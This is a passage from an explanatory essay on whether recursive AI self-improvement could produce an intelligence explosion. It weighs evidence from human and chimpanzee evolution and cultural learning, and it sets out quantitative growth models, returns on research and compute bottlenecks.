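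Careful versions of the argument compare humans with chimpanzees rather than monkeys. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about 6 million years ago, long after the monkeys' line had branched off. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, put the human brain at roughly three times the size of a great ape's. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts it at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Neuron counts fit the lower figure better. The numbers below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* for humans and apes, and from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* for monkeys.

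| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Human total compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.3 billion | 26 times |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 13 times |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 3.1 times |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 2.6 times |
| Human | 86 billion | – |

A thirteenfold difference is hardly a small one, so the macaque makes a poor example. The chimpanzee makes a better one.

### A larger primate brain

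The human brain has an unusually high number of neurons, but its cell counts are otherwise ordinary for a primate. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, which draws on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts in many species, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. It also has the expected share of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The total may be so high because our ancestors overcame a shortage of energy that limits the brains of other apes.

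Growing a bigger brain of the same kind may take little genetic change. Neurons descend from precursor cells that divide repeatedly early in development. If each round of division doubles the precursors, about 1.6 extra rounds (log₂ 3) would triple them. Small changes in the control of genes may have enlarged the human brain in this way by prolonging growth before birth.

Size alone does not explain the gap between monkeys and humans. If it did, AI developers could make a lot of progress by building more of what they already have. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. The cerebellum, a region at the back that helps to control movement, holds 97.5 per cent of them. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone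 has 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

AI progress provides another check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Compute and neurons are different, so the comparison is loose. But if tripling the number of neurons were enough to get from chimpanzee to human intelligence, AI should have made a leap of that kind every year. It has improved very quickly, but no year's models have outclassed the previous year's by as much as people outclass chimpanzees.

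Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in better algorithms, the methods a brain uses to process information. He argues that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. If making the brain four times as large had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, into a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. The shortage of energy weakens this argument, because a human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy and a larger brain is no use to an animal that cannot feed it.

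### Trying things out in the head

In 1993, Vinge suggested why a modest change in brains would matter so much. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only as animals live out each new way of life. Humans can imagine what their ideas would lead to and discard most of the bad ones without trying them. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and that machines would run such simulations much faster still.

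As with Ashby's searches on a model, the advantage depends on how good the model is. Machines would have this advantage in AI research if they could predict the results of experiments better than people can, but making poor predictions faster would help much less.

### Did better brains get harder to improve?

Yudkowsky's main question about human evolution is whether each improvement made the next one harder to find. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to go from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second would have taken 32 million years.

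He also considers a mutation that lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should then shrink the brain to save energy. Human ancestors' brains instead grew larger and used more energy. He concludes that extra neurons must have improved their thinking, and that better thinking must have helped them survive and have children.

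All this was the work of a very poor designer. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and it spreads improvements slowly. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, in a population of *N*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is

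2 × ln(500,000) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 875 generations.

Yudkowsky infers that a mind able to improve itself could advance much faster than natural selection allowed. Natural selection improved brains from the outside, at a fairly steady rate. A self-improving mind would get better at making improvements as it advanced, so it would pass through the same series of improvements at a growing speed. A mind too weak to find worthwhile improvements would stall, and he expects few minds to fall between these two outcomes. Whether he is right depends on how much each improvement adds to the ability to find the next.

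The fossils support part of this. Our ancestors became human without growing brains a hundred times larger, which counts against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in hardware.

It is harder to show that improvements stayed equally easy to find. Nobody has measured how much cleverer *Homo erectus* was than *Australopithecus*, and Yudkowsky accepts that evolution probably came to select more strongly for brains as competition among early humans came to depend on them. If improvements were getting harder to find, stronger selection could have hidden it. He answers that a mutation whose benefit is too small almost never spreads, so the benefits cannot have shrunk very far.

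But that only sets a minimum for the benefit in offspring, which need not match the gain in intelligence. A slightly quicker learner benefits more from living in a group that knows more, so as groups accumulated knowledge, the same small gain in learning could have led to more and more children. Brains also seem to have stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky himself concludes there has been no strong selection for larger brains very recently.

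He also predicted from the same history that engineers who could build something like *Homo erectus* would need relatively little extra work to reach the human level, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture. AI has developed in a different order, with language models writing passable essays before robots could use their hands as well as a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky had allowed that engineers might match an early human's performance without building anything like its brain. If they can, the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to the order in which AI will gain them.

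### Toddlers and apes

Some researchers think the individual brain explains much less of the gap. Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries or a care centre with 105 German children aged two and a half. Each ape or child spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

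If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task. They led mainly on the social ones:

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
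| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Guessing was easier on some tasks than on others, so the differences between species are more informative than the percentages. The largest difference was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills.

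They also point out a weakness in this reading. The children did better on several physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as the one with the noise. Humans may therefore be better at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, whereas the children had most of their growing up ahead of them. So the results show where human development begins to differ from that of apes, but not how well an adult would reason without any culture.

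Other animals' scores raise doubts about the test. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on most of it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains are a small fraction of the size of apes' brains. Either brain size matters less than the analogy assumes, or the test misses much of what separates these species.

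### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

History offers a different kind of evidence, because it lets us compare people with similar brains but different knowledge. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes Sir John Franklin's 1845 British expedition to the Arctic, which had two ships, a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and everyone eventually died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The island was rich in animals, and the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they did not know how to hunt a seal through its breathing hole or sew clothes warm enough for the winter. Roald Amundsen learned these skills from the Netsilik when he spent two winters there from 1903, and his crew survived.

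Groups can also lose such knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows, but could not work out how to make them. They went without them for about 40 years, and their numbers fell, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back.

Joseph Henrich, the third of these researchers, argues in a book that our success comes from "collective brains", groups of people who learn from one another over generations, rather than from innate intelligence. Clarke and Heyes summarize one of the book's claims as saying that humans are not all that smart. Boyd and colleagues, who are more cautious, grant that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain what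 humans have achieved.

An experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) supports the cautious version. People and simple learning programs developed virtual artefacts. People's ability to reason made an important difference to how much they invented, but groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected.

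If culture explains much of the gap, giving one machine a slightly better brain would not by itself produce a comparable gain in ability. A machine cut off from people's knowledge would be in something like Franklin's position, but AI systems learn from a large part of what people have written. They can also share what they learn in ways that people cannot. Genewein and colleagues note, for example, that identical copies of an AI system can pool the changes that training makes to their weights. They think it plausible that the cultural evolution of very advanced AI systems would eventually be much faster than ours.

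More sharing may not always be better. The same report cites an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that can pass on everything might never need such models. If partly connected groups invent the most, a million copies that share every thought could also invent less than a million that keep some of their work separate.

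### What evolution was looking for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a different explanation for the sudden human rise. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes and examines his argument. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not for producing technology, and a talent for building on others' knowledge may have helped little with either until quite late. Evolution could therefore leave easy improvements to that talent untouched for millions of years and then make many of them in a short time. AI developers care about usefulness throughout and would adopt such improvements as they found them, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly than human abilities did.

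This also suggests another interpretation of Yudkowsky's fossil evidence. If evolution had hardly begun to select for improvements of this kind, many easy ones would have remained, and they would have kept coming at a steady rate. AI companies have already spent years and enormous sums looking for improvements. People might have found the easy ones by the time machines take over the search, and we could then infer little from evolution's steady progress about how that search would go.

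One weakness in Christiano's argument is that developers cannot select for usefulness directly. They train models to predict text, or to do well on tasks that a program can score, and then see what the models are useful for. An ability that nobody is measuring could still improve suddenly. People also overlook simple ideas, sometimes for decades. Even if Christiano is right and progress is smooth, it could be fast enough for human designs to fall behind within a few years.

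### Can it happen twice?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the gap cannot be repeated, because it consists of two steps "from zero to one". Humans acquired a symbolic language for expressing and developing complex ideas, and they began to improve on their ancestors' inventions. No other animal does either. A later mind could have better physics than ours, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some, which people have already taken.

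For the same reason, Vinding doubts that advanced machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes Robin Hanson's reply to a similar comparison with goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and have whole sciences devoted to minds. This is a good reply to anyone who expects us to understand nothing about such machines. But engineers could understand machine-designed AI in general terms long after they could no longer compete with it, just as most people who understand the principles of flight can't design an airliner.

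Yudkowsky had answered the objection about one-time steps in 2013. He argued that every gain in a sense happens only once, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. He also doubted that humans had got the full benefit of the steps they had taken. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems might transfer complete skills to each other. He suggested that humans are perhaps only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge.

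The first 1 per cent could still have brought most of the benefit. Against this, Yudkowsky cites the printing press, which came thousands of years after writing. The industrial revolution that followed seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech had. Many other things also changed in those centuries, so the example is only weak evidence against a single, completed step.

Vinding's other argument is that human ability can span a wide range, as it does in chess. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner starts at about 300 and Magnus Carlsen has reached 2882. Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for perfect play, which would put the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers also needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating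 the world champion. This is quite different from the scale people sometimes imagine, on which a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein stand close together, with superintelligence far above them.

The rating scale may explain part of this. Very strong players draw most of their games with one another, which keeps the top ratings close together. Chess also has a perfect way to play, and nobody knows whether AI design has anything similar. But even on Vinding's figures, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2 per cent of the available points in their games. A machine doesn't need to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees to make our designs uncompetitive.

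### Smarter or only faster?

In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asks whether self-improving machines would understand things that people never could, or would only understand the same things sooner. A pack of dogs would presumably never discover relativity, however long they tried. Vinge had made the same point about running a dog's mind at very high speed. Hall doubts that the gap between people and AI would be like the gap between dogs and people.

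Hall separates the intelligence of individuals from the knowledge of the scientific community. A scientist's IQ hardly changes over a career, and today's average scientist may well have a lower IQ than the few who worked in Galileo's time. Science has still advanced enormously, because every better instrument or method spreads to everyone. Hall suggests that thinking may have a threshold like von Neumann's threshold of complexity, above which a mind can take part in this process, and that humans are already above it. A self-improving AI would then resemble a scientific community that runs faster.

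Hall imagines a robot whose brain consists of 100,000 first-rate human minds, each running 100 times as fast as a person. He would call this intellect "hyperhuman", but says those people could have understood everything it could, given enough centuries. AI, he argues, would change only when human knowledge is gained.

To disagree, he says, you would have to believe in a program, originally written by people, that no arrangement of people could simulate at any speed. Yudkowsky's answer to this sort of argument is that someone who cannot grasp linear algebra could, with endless paper and patience, simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated mind would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the writing still would not. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same. So the ability to simulate any mind does not show that humans have crossed a final threshold of generality,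 beyond which they can understand every idea. Chimpanzees apparently cannot represent the number thirty-seven, and some ideas may be just as inaccessible to us.

The disagreement over whether some ideas are beyond human understanding is hard to settle, because nobody can name one. The answer may not matter much for human-designed AI. If machines did a century of research in a year, human designers working alone would soon be a hundred years behind, even if they could understand all of the machines' designs.

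### How much one case can support

Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in construction and differ in size by a factor of about three, yet humans achieve enormously more. This is good evidence that similar minds can differ greatly in ability, so a machine built on roughly the same principles as a human mind would not necessarily have roughly human abilities.

The comparison between monkeys and humans can't be used to estimate the size of another gap, because a chimpanzee's tools and a Moon rocket can't be measured on a common scale. It is also a poor guide to speed. Human brains took millions of years to evolve, and people much like us were living in Africa 70,000 years ago. An observer then would have seen a clever ape with good stone tools. Nearly all the achievements that make the gap look so wide came later, many in the last few centuries, with little further change in the brain.

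Humans arose through natural selection, not through design by chimpanzees' ancestors, so the comparison doesn't answer Chollet's objection that no intelligent entity has designed a smarter one. At most, it suggests what a better mind might achieve once it existed.

A single leap also doesn't show how easily another could happen. Yudkowsky lists a selection effect among the complications, since people can study the evolution of intelligence only on a planet where it happened. If there are planets where evolution never got beyond something like a chimpanzee, no one there can study how hard the last step was.

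## Does each generation improve enough to keep the process going?

In step 4 of the argument, each machine designs a better successor. This could go on for ever without the machines becoming much better than the first one. Suppose that the first successor is 50 per cent better at design than its maker, the next is 25 per cent better than that, the next 12.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine beats its designer, yet the line never reaches 2.4 times its starting ability:

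1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × 1.0625 × … ≈ 2.38.

If each machine is 50 per cent better than the last, ability rises about 58-fold in ten generations and about 3,300-fold in twenty. Ability can also grow without limit when the gains shrink. With gains of a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on, it rises to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times its starting level, though it takes 198 generations to reach 100 times. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink and how long each generation takes.

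### An equation for the loop

Many models of recursive self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r.

A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast that ability is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how much present ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, an AI system that is twice as able improves twice as fast. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so if the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

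| r | First four doublings, in years | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Ability becomes infinite after about 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Ability becomes infinite after 2 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation must become dominant before that date. The equation could still describe a long period of growth well.

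Deciding what A should measure is harder. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially if you measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The value of r therefore depends on which scale you choose. In recent models, A often stands for efficiency, the amount of work an AI system can do with a given amount of compute, which avoids the question.

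### Where the exponent comes from

Many of these studies borrow a model of research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model always slows down, because 1 − β is less than 1.

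Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the available compute, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If compute stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, new ideas become harder to find, which alone would cut the percentage growth rate to 0.71 of what it was. But the same compute now runs twice as many AI researchers, which raises the rate 1.62-fold. The net effect is 0.71 × 1.62 ≈ 1.15, so growth gets 15 per cent faster with each doubling. If β were 0.9, ideas would become harder to find more quickly. The same calculation would give 0.87, so growth would get 13 per cent slower with each doubling.

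Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an explosion in AI labour, since the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Real developers could also try to make them more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Chalmers traced the idea of a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff. Each doubling of computing speed halves the wait for the next, which is the case r = 2. If the first doubling takes two years, then after t years the computers are 4 ÷ (4 − t) times as fast as at the start. They are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three and eight times as fast after three and a half, and their speed grows without limit as t approaches four years.

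Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more careful model, in which somebody has to pay for the machines. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years with a normal number of computer scientists, and every two years if AI makes that community twice as large. Let c be the size of the community, starting at 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

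dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c.

R is yearly spending on AI scientists, scaled so that when R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The number 0.173 is ln 2 ÷ 4, which makes the price halve every four years when c is 1. Together, the two equations make c grow at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, so it reaches infinity in a finite time. That takes about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21½ years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop.

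Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down. He still expected growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, and thought that even this would be like introducing a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, in a single year. He also noted that the fall in prices had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and that expecting more of them was a matter of faith.

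In Jones's terms, Solomonoff's model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and each halving of the price is no harder than the last. Chips have not behaved like that, because Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law has taken more and more researchers. The model therefore demonstrates well how the loop works, but its dates are unreliable.

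### The time it takes to make a successor

These equations also assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a successor can't design anything until it is finished. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and replaces the continuous equation with separate steps.

Suppose each generation takes a month and raises ability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five months. If it grew continuously instead, with dA/dt = A², it would become infinite at the end of the first month. With monthly steps, it always stays finite, because there are only finitely many steps before any given date and each adds a finite amount. But it grows faster than any exponential, since the number of digits roughly doubles every month.

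Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The gains must add up without limit, and the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. For example, generations of one month, half a month, a quarter and so on take two months in total, so adding just one unit of ability per generation would make ability infinite within that time. If the generations instead take one month, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, and even enormous gains in each generation cannot make ability infinite in a finite time.

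A lower limit on the generation time therefore rules out an infinite explosion, and Ord thinks such a limit is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train large models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

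Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more hopeful about shortening the loop. If AI systems made training 30 times as efficient, developers could use part of the gain to train a model ten times as large and the rest to finish it in a third of the time. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 months. Ord's objection seems right here, because training time cannot keep falling by a fixed percentage for ever. But it could keep falling that way for quite a while, and the period before it reaches a limit may be the important one.

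Even ordinary exponential growth could be very fast. If each generation is 50 per cent better than the last and takes three months, ability rises fivefold in a year. If each takes a week, it rises more than a billionfold. Ord himself warns that making AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Multiplying round the loop

Whether progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent, and multiplies the elasticities together. If the product is above 1, a 1 per cent improvement leads to more than 1 per cent of further improvement, and progress accelerates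 by itself. If it is below 1, the effect dies away.

Their main loop has three links:

- **From research to better algorithms.** They take algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute to train a model of the same ability. They assume that research effort, including staff and compute, has also been tripling, which makes this elasticity 1.
- **From better algorithms to more capable models.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
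- **From more capable models to more research.** They have almost no direct evidence about this link, so they work out how strong it would have to be.

For the total to reach 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent, so one whole point must raise it by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

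To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about their use of Claude, Anthropic's engineers estimated their gain at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The total around the loop is then about 0.6, well short of 1.

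If the number of researchers and the amount of compute keep growing as before, and the elasticities stay the same, a total of 0.6 would still eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). Progress would not keep accelerating, and it would slow down if those inputs stopped growing.

The estimate is very rough, and small changes can reverse the answer. Engineers may overrate their own gains, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. If the true gain was twofold rather than fourfold, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent a point. The fourfold figure also comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If all of the gain came during the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

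The threshold is just as uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

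Even a total above 1 might not last. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, for example, AI can at most double that, so progress could surge while AI makes such improvements and then stall. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where tests are quick and clear, without improving as much at work that is hard to score.

### Fast progress is weak evidence

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold by a different method. It divides the extra research productivity that an improvement brings by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation to the next. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress does not prove that AI is driving its own improvement. A loop that has just passed the threshold may speed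 up too slowly for anyone to notice.

The same model shows why studying one company at a time can mislead. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but across both, each improvement leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much in the next round, so the process grows. This would happen only if discoveries spread quickly, since an improvement that a rival learns about a year later may no longer be worth much. Burtsev also finds that such growth can be strong but temporary if the remaining improvements become hard enough to find.

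### What software research has returned so far

Another approach uses the history of human research. In Jones's model, λ is greater than β when λ ÷ β is above 1. This ratio, which can be called the return on research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the same name used for the exponent in the growth equation. The two are different numbers, but the threshold for both is 1.

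They explain it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed set of computers. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same computers can run two such researchers. In one case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. In the other, it takes 1.5 times as many:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, first case | Months, first case | Papers needed, second case | Months, second case |
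|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows in the first case, where the return on research is about 0.6. In the second case, the return is about 1.7, and the doublings speed up so much that an endless series of them would take eight months in total. Progress would keep a steady pace if the number of papers needed doubled each time, because the number of researchers also doubles.

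For real software, Eth and Davidson mostly rely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate of the return for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. After allowing for other sources of progress, such as better use of trained models, Eth and Davidson guess that the return for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

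Most of these figures are above 1, but they may be too high. Researchers' computers were also getting much more powerful while they made these discoveries, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers may have come from having more compute for experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore reduce their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which AI does the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. They put the chance of a software explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

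A return below 1 could still bring a burst of progress. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings amount to about a thirtyfold improvement in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable with recent yearly progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

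Uploaded engineers with too few laboratories would spend most of their time waiting, and AI researchers with too few chips could have the same problem. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the chip constraint among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and compute start out equally important, and thinking then increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, total research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, no matter how much more thinking is added.

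In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, this suggests they can replace one with the other. The estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking can replace compute fairly easily.

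They then changed one assumption to reflect that researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which have grown enormously. In that case, progress depends on how many large experiments a company can afford. The price of each has risen faster than pay, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

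Whitfill and Wu consider a software explosion possible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier to find, even for a fixed human staff, and they find that implausible.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method depends on changes over time. If the true ratio changed a lot, both results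 could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson argue that fixed compute might be less of an obstacle than it seems. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI systems doing the research could find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and study each result more thoroughly. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute.

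The first of these reasons fails if the experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models. Those models use all the compute available for training, however efficient the algorithms are, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. The most important question is therefore how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If small experiments are good predictors, the first of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is the better guide.

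Some answers fall between the two extremes. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suppose that compute contributes about two-thirds of research effort and thinking about one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers then adds only a third as much as doubling everything. This cuts the return on research about threefold, to below 1. Their earlier range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. To test the question directly, they propose randomly assigning different compute budgets to research teams.

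### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency (the work AI does per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

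An explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do slow overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the return on research separately for capability and efficiency. The capability estimate, based on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, is 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency estimate is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but both ranges are wide and extend below 1. When he drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases.

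The model leaves out compute for experiments and for training, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of the probability of an explosion. The model is more useful for showing that the rate of progress in efficiency is important to measure. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

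### The case against sustained growth

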